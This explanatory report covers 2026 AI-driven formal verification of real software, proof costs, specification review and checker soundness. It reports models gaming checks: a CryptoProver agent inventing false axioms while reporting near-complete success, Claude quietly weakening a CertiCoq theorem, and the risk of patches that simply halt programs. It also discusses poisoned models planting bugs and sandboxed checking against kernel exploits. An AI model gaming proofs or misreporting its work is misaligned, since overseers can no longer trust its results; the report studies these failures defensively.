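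Verified code can still be wrong if the AI model's formal description of it is inaccurate, because the model's proofs are about that description. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a data store, implements a published protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the version in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

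Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal description mechanically, by fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every program it affects. A safeguard that takes less work is to run the formal description and the real program on the same inputs. Serbanuta and colleagues did both. They translated the VeriContest programs with a tool and ran 105 of the translations on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched.

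The argument fits the evidence for short programs. Opus 5.5 proved every theorem in VeriContest when people supplied the specifications. GPT-5.5 often wrote incorrect specifications, though newer models may do better. For larger software, proof is also still a bottleneck. Vero's agents received finished specifications, but even the best agent left more than a third of the repositories incomplete.

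## What has been proved about software in real use?

In 2026, AI agents proved properties of software that many people already use, including compression libraries and part of Signal's encryption code. People wrote nearly all of that software, and many of the proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. The five main projects differ in what they proved and in where the specification came from:

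| Code | Property | Source of the specification | What the proof describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | A test program never crashes | The libraries' existing tests | RISC-V machine code |
| A small program that uses Signal's library | Messages stay secret and authentic | Google DeepMind's researchers | ARM machine code |
| The decoder in liblzma, a compression library | No invalid memory access, and correct results | People, with changes suggested by agents | C source code |
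| Two cryptographic libraries | Functions meet their contracts | People for public functions, agents for many internal ones | Rust source code |
| CPython, the standard Python interpreter | Various, for single functions | AI agents | A copy of the code in Lean |

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, which Anthropic announced in October in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved that 239 test programs from 123 libraries never crash on inputs smaller than 64 MB. All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

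A library in OSS-Fuzz has at least one fuzz test, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of them.

A theorem can cover them all. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system produces one:

1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It also inserts checks that make the program crash if it uses memory it shouldn't, because such an error might otherwise corrupt data silently.
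2. The system combines the machine code with formal models of the processor and of Linux. From these it generates the theorem, which is roughly "for every input under 64 MB, this program ends normally". Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The system generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

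The model could exploit the last step by making the program stop before it does anything, since such a program never crashes. The system therefore penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit.

Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test may compress its input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this test never fails also shows that compression loses no data for any input under the limit.

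The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The whole effort took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

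### What the no-crash proofs found and what they leave out

Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to write the proofs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Finding these bugs may matter more to users than the proofs, because a fix helps everyone who installs it, while each proof holds only under certain assumptions.

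The theorems assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones have other processors, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. Where Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove, so the 239 test programs are the successes from a larger set of attempts.

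A more basic limitation is that a fuzz test usually uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads the next few bytes of a file. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
read(file, length):
    if file.position >= file.size: return nothing
    if length > file.size: length = file.size
    copy `length` bytes, starting at file.position
    file.position = file.position + length
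```

The third line has a bug. It should limit `length` to the number of bytes that remain, `file.size - file.position`. The fuzz test opens a file, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. The position is 0 for that read, so the number of remaining bytes equals the file size and the bug has no effect. The proof that this test never crashes is therefore correct.

Suppose another program reads 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte file. The first read moves the position to 40, leaving 24 bytes. The second read copies 40 bytes anyway, and the last 16 come from whatever follows the file in memory. Reading a file in pieces is the normal way to use such a function, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

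The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have bugs like this. But the method leaves this gap because a theorem about a fuzz test covers only the calls that the test makes.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with *verification harnesses*. A harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out any list that follows the library's rules. A proof that the harness never crashes then covers every program that follows those rules. The harness has to exclude lists that break the rules, such as one that reads from a file after closing it, because a crash would be the caller's fault.

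The researchers used AI agents to work out the rules for 29 libraries and write the harnesses. They checked the harnesses by hand and published them as a challenge for others to prove. These proofs will be harder because they must cover lists of calls of any length. The harness also becomes a specification, which can be wrong. If it forbids a legal list of calls, the proof won't cover any bug that the list would trigger.

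### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved much stronger properties, but of only one program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the program as a small command-line tool that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages using libsignal, the library that contains the Signal messaging app's encryption code. The proofs are about the program's machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones.

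People decided what to prove, and AI agents wrote the proofs. According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, the agents used the model Gemini Carbon, and Signal's staff commented on the method. The agents established four main properties:

- *Confidentiality:* an attacker can't read the messages.
- *Authenticity:* an attacker can't forge a message from either person.
- *Forward secrecy:* an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.
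- *Post-compromise security:* after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two devices have exchanged new keys.

These proofs assume that the attacker is using an ordinary computer with limited computing power, and that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. A separate proof covers attacks by future quantum computers, but only for the secrecy of the handshake, when the two devices agree on their first keys. That proof is *symbolic*, meaning it assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. It can show that the program never leaks the key, but it can't rule out a mathematical attack on the encryption itself.

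The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million, perhaps because it counts only part of the proof code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define the security properties and the behavior of the processor's instructions. DeepMind has published the files (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs*, 2026).

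DeepMind also tested whether its theorems could expose real mistakes. The researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program, and the system proved that each copy violated one of the symbolic theorems. This works like planting bugs to test a contract, and it is good evidence that those theorems aren't trivially true. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known to the researchers. Separately, the agents marked about 1 percent of the code for people to examine more closely.

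The proofs don't cover the rest of libsignal or the generation of keys. Excluding key generation is important because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break anything else. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, recall a faulty change to Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that made keys guessable.

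### Machine code or source code?

Both of these projects proved properties of machine code, while verifiers such as Dafny and Verus work on source code. The difference matters if the compiler has a bug. Suppose it drops the multiplication by 60 from the pump function. A proof about the source code would still be valid, but the pump would deliver a sixtieth of the dose. A proof about the machine code would fail because the multiplication isn't there.

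To rely on one of Anthropic's proofs, people have to trust three things:

- the theorem, including the fuzz test that it describes
- the formal models of RISC-V and Linux
- Rocq's kernel and the computer that runs it

The compiler that built the library isn't on the list. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a model of a processor also works for programs in any language. It even covers machine code that people write by hand to make a program faster.

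However, machine code is harder to reason about than source code, because the compiler has discarded most of the names, types and structure that help people and tools follow a program. The proof also applies to only one compiled version, so someone has to update it if the developers change a line or use a different compiler.

Modelling the processor can be difficult too. RISC-V has a fairly simple instruction set, but the x86 processors in most servers and many laptops are much harder to model. A proof for x86 would apply to far more of the machines in use. Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 used AI models with expert guidance to prove how a complete x86 Linux program behaves. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

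Another approach is to write a copy of the program in a proof language and prove properties of the copy. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, did this with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents rewrote CPython's functions in Lean line by line and compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished when a second agent had checked the work.

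So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16 percent of the code that needs checking. The Lean files contain 613,318 lines and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but ordinary Python code can trigger about 55 that crash Python or corrupt its memory.

The copies have to reproduce the awkward details of the original. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range, such as the 4 numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9) from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3. The C code's 64-bit arithmetic can overflow, and the Lean copy overflows in the same way. `groovy-verify` instead treats integers as unlimited by default.

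The weakness of this approach is that the copy may not match the original. Tens of thousands of matching results are strong evidence that the two agree, but they don't prove it. A proof about the machine code avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a copy.

### The decoder in liblzma

Liblzma is the compression library behind the `xz` file format. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) proves 22 theorems about the C functions that decompress data. Each theorem guarantees that one function never makes an invalid memory access and that any result it returns is correct. As in Dafny, each proof relies on the contracts of the other functions that the function calls.

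"Correct" here means that the result matches a *model*, a simpler version of the function, written in Rocq. People reviewed and approved every model and contract. The agents, which ran in Claude Code, could change only the proofs. If an agent concluded that a contract was impossible to prove, it had to explain why and suggest a correction, which a person could accept or reject. A separate agent coordinated the work, which took 1,595 sessions over 70 days.

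The largest proof is for the function `lzma_decode`. Its 338 lines of C needed 183,268 lines of proof, or about 540 for each line of code. The proof is this long partly because the function uses many macros, abbreviations that the compiler expands before it does anything else. After expansion, the function has 1,934 lines.

The researchers also had to rewrite this function before verifying it, because the original jumps into the middle of a loop, which their tools don't support. They replaced the jumps with a variable that records which step comes next. The theorem is about the rewritten function, which could behave differently from the original if they made a mistake in rewriting it.

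The proofs exposed one kind of error in the C code. When the input is empty, the code adds zero to a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) and subtracts one null pointer from another. Compilers usually give the expected result, but the C standard doesn't require it.

The theorems leave out several parts of the library:

- the code that reads the `.xz` file format and checks files for damage
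- all the code that compresses data
- whether the functions always finish
- whether separately maintained contracts for a function and its caller agree

The library is also a favourable case. The researchers rejected other C programs, including SQLite, because they were too large or used features that the tools couldn't handle.

In 2024, someone hid a backdoor in liblzma. These proofs would not have stopped the attack, because it relied on the scripts that build and release the library rather than on a memory error in its C code. A proof about the released machine code would cover the program that people installed, but its specification would also have to rule out the backdoor's behavior, since a backdoor doesn't have to make a program crash.

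### Two cryptographic libraries

Sun and colleagues built CryptoProver, a system in which a coding agent verifies Rust libraries with Verus. They first tried it on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses and that its developers had already verified. The agent received the code, the contracts of the library's public functions, and a collection of trusted definitions and mathematical facts, and it wasn't allowed to change any of them. It had to write the proofs and the missing contracts for internal functions.

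Letting the agent write internal contracts is fairly safe if the public ones are fixed. If a helper's contract is too weak, verification fails for the code that calls it, as with Dafny's absolute-value method, so the weakness doesn't go unnoticed.

The agent, using Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours at a cost of $466.99. The library's developers had needed three people and five months, but the agent had less to do because the contracts and trusted facts were already in place. The researchers blocked the agent's access to the developers' proof and the project's history, but the model's training data may still have included parts of the proof.

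The second library avoids that problem because nobody had verified it before. It is RustCrypto's implementation of ChaCha20, an encryption method defined in the public standard RFC 8439. People wrote a formal version of the standard, and CryptoProver proved that the code follows it. The proof covers the code that works on any processor, but not the faster versions that use special instructions to process several numbers at once.

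In an earlier attempt to verify curve25519-dalek, the agent only had to fill in the missing proofs, and it reported success on 97.1 percent of the work. The researchers' audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that the agent had invented. Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked by themselves but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

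The agent's instructions prohibited both, but nothing enforced those prohibitions. The system did automatically check a third rule, against changing the specification, and the agent never got round it in 451 rounds of work. The researchers concluded that a rule needs an automatic check, and they built eight such checks into the final system.

In a fresh session, the same model found correct versions of all 11 statements and proved them for $45, so the agent's cheating wasn't due to the proofs being too hard. The invented axioms that the researchers traced came from very long sessions, in which the agent's work got worse as its record of earlier steps grew.

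### Which results apply to code that models write?

Nearly all of these proofs are about code that people wrote. The exceptions include Claude's patches to the open-source libraries. OpenNET also describes a new program from the Anthropic project, an interpreter for part of Python that a model wrote in Rust and the researchers checked with Verus.

A proof checker checks a program the same way whoever wrote it, so the methods should also work on AI-written programs. The results so far may still not apply to them, because existing software differs from new software in two important ways.

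People have used and tested established software for years, so a claim such as "this library never crashes" is nearly true before anyone tries to prove it. A few patches may be enough to make it true. New code from a model may need more repairs. However, a model that writes both the code and the proof can choose code that is easy to verify. Some of Vero's agents did this, although their programs were less efficient.

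Second, existing software often comes with something that can serve as a specification. Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests that the libraries already had, and CryptoProver used contracts from an earlier verification. A team with new code has neither. If it asks a model to write a fuzz test, a proof would at least cover every input instead of a random sample. But if the test calls the wrong functions, a proof wouldn't make it useful.

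CryptoProver's arrangement is probably the easiest to adapt. People would write the contracts for the public functions, and the agent would write everything below them, including the code. Automatic checks would stop the agent from changing these contracts or adding axioms.

Published standards could provide some of those contracts. In the Anthropic project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the standard RFC 1950. Once someone writes such a standard in a formal language, a team can use it to check any new implementation, including one written by a model. This works for encryption, compression and file formats, where many programs must follow the same rules. A hospital that wants its own rules for the pump would still have to write the specification itself.

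## How much checking work remains, and who does it?

Language models can now write most of the proofs, and computers check them. People still have to decide what a program should do and make sure that the specification matches. The work has five parts:

| Part of the work | Who can do most of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing annotations, such as units, contracts and invariants | Models, but people must check the units and contracts |
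| Finding proofs | Models |
| Running the checker | Computers |
| Reading the specification | People |
| Repairing proofs after the code changes | Models, if the requirements stay the same |

### What proofs cost before language models

People usually judge how much work proof used to take by two projects from the 2000s. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, whose proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Tools and libraries took about 9 of those person-years, and the proof of seL4 itself took 11. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years.

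About 80 percent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages went into establishing invariants. The work also exposed 144 defects in the C code, after early use of the kernel had exposed 16.

The other project is CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program does. It took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Proof makes up 76 percent of those lines, the compiler 14 percent, and definitions of the languages involved 10 percent.

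### Finding proofs

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes the 7,800-line compiler proof that Claude wrote in about four days. The compiler, CertiCoq, translates programs from Rocq's language into C. Experts had spent several months proving by hand that one of its steps preserves a program's meaning, and Claude Opus 4.6 adapted their proof to a related step.

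The four days are elapsed time, and the model worked alone for some of them. Nobody logged the hours that people spent guiding it, so we don't know how much human work it saved. The model also depended heavily on the experts' earlier proof. When Paraskevopoulou first asked it to finish an abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines, it got stuck repeating similar failures. It succeeded after starting again with the experts' proof as a template.

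At one point the model couldn't prove a claim about programs that run forever, so it weakened the claim until the proof was trivial and didn't report the problem. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker claim was true. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change while working on a later theorem.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 project to formalise a research paper in Lean with Claude Code. Occasionally the model got a concept wrong, wrote the error into its comments and relied on those comments later. Undoing these mistakes took so long that the author thinks the project probably took longer than it would have by hand.

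Models have improved a lot since then, and their proofs are now cheap compared with people's time. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the VeriContest programs for $1,792. People took about seven minutes to review each VeriContest specification, or about 117 hours for 1,007 problems. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost about $11,700, more than six times as much as the proofs.

The cost of proofs is also falling, because cheaper models can now prove most of the same theorems. Proofs about larger programs cost more, and failed attempts also use tokens.

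### Writing annotations

A unit checker is useful only if someone has attached the right units. In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018), Ore, Elbaum and colleagues measured how well people do this. They recruited 71 programmers online, all of whom had passed a short test. The study used 20 code snippets from open-source robotics projects, each with one variable highlighted. The programmers had to choose the variable's unit from 21 options, including "no units" and "other".

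Some questions came with a suggested unit and a warning that it might not be correct:

| Suggestion | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Correct | 73% |
| Wrong | 28% |

Without a suggestion, a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. More experienced programmers were not significantly more accurate. Clear names seemed to matter more than simple units. Everyone recognised a quaternion, a way of describing a rotation, when the value came from a function called `convertPlanarPhi2Quaternion`, but 10 of 12 answers were wrong for two variables that were angles in radians.

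The programmers hadn't written the code or trained for the task, so the people who wrote a program would probably do better. Still, the results suggest why people find unit checking onerous. Danish and colleagues needed 71 annotations to check about 900 lines of scientific code. Adding these annotations would take three hours at the experiment's average of 152 seconds per answer, right or wrong, and about half the units would be wrong.

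A model can write annotations much faster than people can, but people then have to check them and may not do it well. When Ore and colleagues gave a wrong suggestion, 31 percent of the wrong answers repeated it. The researchers picked those suggestions at random, and a model's mistakes would probably be more plausible. *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a larger study with 97 developers, found that showing three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit and avoided the harm.

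Invariants and assertions don't need the same human checking, because a false one makes the proof fail.

### Running the checker

Checking takes no human effort, but a slow checker delays a model that works by trial and error. For CertiCoq, the model had to recompile after every fix. In a 2026 project to repair a large Rocq proof, OpenAI's Codex ran 2,131 proof checks in 59 hours of active work, about one every 100 seconds.

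Better tools can reduce the waiting. Codex could get the remaining proof goals directly from Rocq, without recompiling a whole file to read the error messages. For its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a platform that sped up compilation by separating theorem statements from their proofs. An agent using a theorem needs its statement, but doesn't need to process its proof again.

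### How well do people read specifications?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right only 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to accept the rules, so they did worst on the faulty ones, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

Some, but not all, participants knew formal methods. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions about what happens over time, so people might do better with a short contract for a single function.

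A specialist working carefully can find many errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared 300 formal problems with their English descriptions. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply a test case that exposed it and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more, but it is not known how many errors both methods missed.

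Asking people whether a specification looks good is a weaker test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated specifications from an AI system about as highly as the reference versions. The ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a missing requirement.

This reading is still necessary because models can't yet write reliable specifications. Wang and colleagues found that model-written specifications often made the verifier reject correct programs, and that syntax errors explained only part of the problem.

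But people can reduce how much they have to read. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that one invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of function specifications. In Eisele's stock program, for example, a reviewer could read "stock is never negative" once instead of in every operation's contract.

### When does a proof save reading?

DeepMind's proofs about Signal's encryption code depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, reading them would take 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. Reading the 6.5 million lines of proof at that speed would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 working years, but people don't need to read them because Lean's kernel checks them.

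In 130 hours, the same reviewer could instead read 26,000 lines of program code. If a line of formal definitions takes as long to read as a line of code, the proof saves reading only when the program is longer than 26,000 lines. If it takes twice as long, the program has to be longer than 52,000 lines.

The same calculation for the two older projects gives only modest savings:

| | Formal specification or definitions | Reading time | Program | Reading time |
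|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 25 hours | 8,700 lines | 44 hours |
| CompCert | 4,200 lines | 21 hours | 5,900 lines | 29 hours |

These figures are rough. The CompCert definitions include languages used only inside the compiler, which a reviewer could skip. The seL4 figure leaves out other things people have to trust, such as the formal model of C. The main benefit of these proofs is greater certainty, because someone who reads every line of a program can still miss a bug.

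The savings grow when several programs share the same definitions. Suppose 20,000 of the 26,000 trusted lines describe the processor and the other 6,000 are specific to one program. For ten such programs, reviewers would read 20,000 + 10 × 6,000 = 80,000 lines, which averages 40 hours per program. A proof also saves reading each time someone changes the code but keeps the specification, since a reviewer would otherwise have to check every change.

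Some useful specifications are very short. The main theorem about lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, takes only a few lines to state (Lean, 2026). It is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, as long as the data fits within a chosen size limit. A reviewer can check that statement much faster than they can check the library. But a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so someone has to check separately that the library makes files smaller.

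A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour spends 18 seconds on each line, so the pump contract's two conditions take 36 seconds to read and the function's one line of arithmetic takes 18. The proof therefore saves no reading, and the reviewer has to check the factors of 60 and 1,000 whether they read the contract or the function.

If the function grew to 300 lines, perhaps to support several pump models, reading it would take 90 minutes. The contract could stay the same and still take 36 seconds to read. But the contract covers only the rate, so if the longer function also records each order, someone has to read the recording code or write a specification for it. In both versions, someone also has to check that the calling code passes the patient's actual weight.

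### Repairing proofs after a change

The seL4 team found that the cost of repairing a proof depended less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it affected:

| Change to seL4 | Designing and writing the code | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new operation combining existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
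| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

The reply permissions affected less than 5 percent of the code, but they broke assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel.

As in Dafny, an edit that leaves a program's behavior unchanged can break a proof in Lean. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) edited short Lean programs, proved that the edits preserved the programs' behavior, and rechecked the original proofs. When an edit moved some or all of a function's code into a helper function, only 4 percent of human-written proofs still passed, compared with 13 to 27 percent of proofs from three small specialised models.

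Many of these proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its code. After the edit, that code is only a call to the helper, so the next step may fail. Repairs were often easy, as a standard change to a single name fixed 51 of the 54 human-written proofs and 58 of the 85 model-written ones on which the researchers tried it. Larger programs may be harder to repair.

When the requirements change, a person may have to judge whether a new invariant is right. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a change to a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that other programs no longer need. The original proof assumed that data never changes after a program creates it, which means an older object can't point to a newer one. The new version had to allow changes, so this invariant was no longer true.

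Codex proposed a replacement rule that allows an older object to point to a newer one if the collector has a record of the pointer. Wang had to decide whether this was the right rule for the collector or merely a convenient way to complete the proof. The repair took 12 days and 415 human prompts, on top of earlier human work on the code and proof.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the collector's contract still included the old assumption. The proof about the C code therefore did not cover the situations that the new version was supposed to handle. Wang and Codex removed the assumption and repaired the proof again.

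Models can also extend existing proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou describes using them to extend the CertiCoq proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. This worked, though "not without frustration and limitations".

### Can proofs speed up development?

A fixed specification lets agents rewrite code without a person reading every change. Lorica (2026) argues in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* that proofs could therefore speed up development. The main example is lean-zip, which agents repeatedly changed to make it run faster. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to repair the proof before keeping the change.

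In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program. Some other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. The proof doesn't cover speed, so the agents also needed benchmarks to tell which changes helped.

Tests alone can miss a harmful shortcut. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed every test. Formal verification would have blocked this change if the specification had required the database to keep its data.

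Lean-zip shows that agents can improve code under a fixed specification. We can't tell from it whether the proof saved time, because there was no comparable project without one.

The argument is strongest when requirements rarely change, as with compression, encryption and compilers. It is also strong when new code must do exactly what old code did. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool generates the translation's specification from the original program, so nobody has to write one. But a faithful translation preserves the original program's bugs.

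When requirements change often, people have to keep revising the specification. Suppose the hospital decides to limit its pumps to 10 mL/h, which the current contract does not allow. Someone has to decide whether the function should refuse an order that needs a higher rate, or deliver less of the drug and raise an alarm. An agent could then update the function and its proof, but the code that calls the function may have to change too.

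## Can a proof replace trust in the model that wrote the code?

A proof can replace trust in the model, but only for the properties that the proof covers. People then have to trust the specification, the checker, and the software and hardware that run the program. They also have to prevent harm that the specification doesn't mention.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. At the time, the stranger was a person who wanted to add fast code to someone else's system, such as a filter for network traffic. The method has four steps:

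1. The receiver publishes a *safety policy*. It lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and the preconditions and postconditions that apply where the program meets the receiver's own code.
2. The sender compiles the program, adds loop invariants, and works out a formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The sender proves the formula and attaches the proof.
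3. The receiver works out the formula again from the program that arrived, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the program as often as it likes, with no run-time checks.

Because of the third step, the sender's honesty doesn't matter. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature is weaker evidence, because it shows only who sent the program, and trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously.

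Necula's main example was a hand-optimised program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof showed that the program reads only permitted memory and returns an integer. A program that always returned 0 would also have passed the same check. These guarantees were enough for the receiver, who wanted to protect the rest of the system and could apply one policy to every program.

### The argument for AI-written code

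Someone who asks a model for a program usually wants more than protection from it. The program also has to do its job, so each one needs its own specification. With that change, the argument for accepting the code has four premises:

1. The specification says what we want.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
3. The program runs as the proof assumes it will.
4. Nothing harmful lies outside the specification.

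If all four premises are true, the program is safe to use, whoever wrote it, because none of them is about the model. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) therefore recommends proof as a defence against models that someone has deliberately corrupted. An attacker who poisons a model's training data could make it plant subtle bugs that evade a known set of tests. The receiver can check the code against a fixed specification written independently of the model.

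But a malicious author would also look for the weakest premise. A rare flaw in a checker matters much more if the author is searching for such flaws, since few honest mistakes would trigger it.

The first premise fails most often because the specification is weak. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For example, a person could review a simple program that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list by trying every start and end. The model would then write a fast version and prove that the two always agree. This helps only when the simple version is much easier to read than the fast one. The pump function is already one line of arithmetic, so there is no simpler version to compare it with.

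### Can the checker be wrong?

De Moura wrote in February 2026 that "a proof cannot be gamed", but in July Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, either of which could make the kernel accept a false theorem.

According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, exposed the second. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example and reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers published a fix an hour later.

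Ordinary Lean proofs still have value despite these bugs. A false theorem got through only when a proof used an unusual flaw, and developers can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. But language models sometimes exploit gaps in checking, so a proof from a model needs a stricter check than one from a trusted colleague.

Lean's recommended tool for this is Comparator. A person first writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the model's proof in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can access, and exports it. It then runs the exported proof through the kernel outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file. Lean's manual says this should be necessary only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes. Code from a model that was rewarded for passing checks during training is arguably high-risk too.

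*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used a similar design to test models on 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Each attempt used three separate containers with no network access: one where the model worked, one with a clean copy of Lean to compile the proof, and one to check the result. Only the text of the proof left the first container, so the model couldn't affect the result by altering its own copy of Lean.

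The checker in that study, SafeVerify, accepted solutions to 147 conjectures from Claude Opus 4.8. Adamczewski then rechecked the model's submissions with Comparator, which rejected solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected for running out of time or memory. This reduced the total to 144. The close agreement is reassuring, but SafeVerify and, by default, Comparator both rely on Lean's kernel, so a bug in the kernel could cause both to accept an invalid proof.

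A second kernel, written separately, can catch such bugs. Lean's *Comparator* page explains how to add one called nanoda. A proof exploiting the second July bug could get past Comparator with the official kernel, but Lean reports that nanoda didn't have that bug. Nanoda had a different bug, which its developers had only just fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. It is therefore much harder to get a false proof past two kernels than one, but still possible. Lean also runs a public test of independent checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, which ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

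De Moura adds that the company supplying the model shouldn't also control the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

### The bug outside lean-zip's proof

A correct proof can also fail to protect users because the program depends on unverified software. The compression library lean-zip is an example. Kim Morrison, of the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write it as a Lean version of the widely used C library zlib. It passed zlib's tests, and Claude then proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB returns the original.

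In April 2026, Gopinathan asked Claude to attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code that it knew had a proof. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105.8 million runs in all. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

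One was in the library's own code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records how large its contents are, and the code requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could crash the program if the recorded size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

The other was in Lean's *run-time system*, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, it requested *n* + 24 bytes, because each array also needs a 24-byte header. But 64-bit numbers wrap round to 0 at 2<sup>64</sup>, so if *n* was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum came to 23. The program then received a 23-byte block and could write past its end. Attackers can sometimes use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. Lean's release notes record a fix on 14 April that makes such a request cause an out-of-memory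 error.

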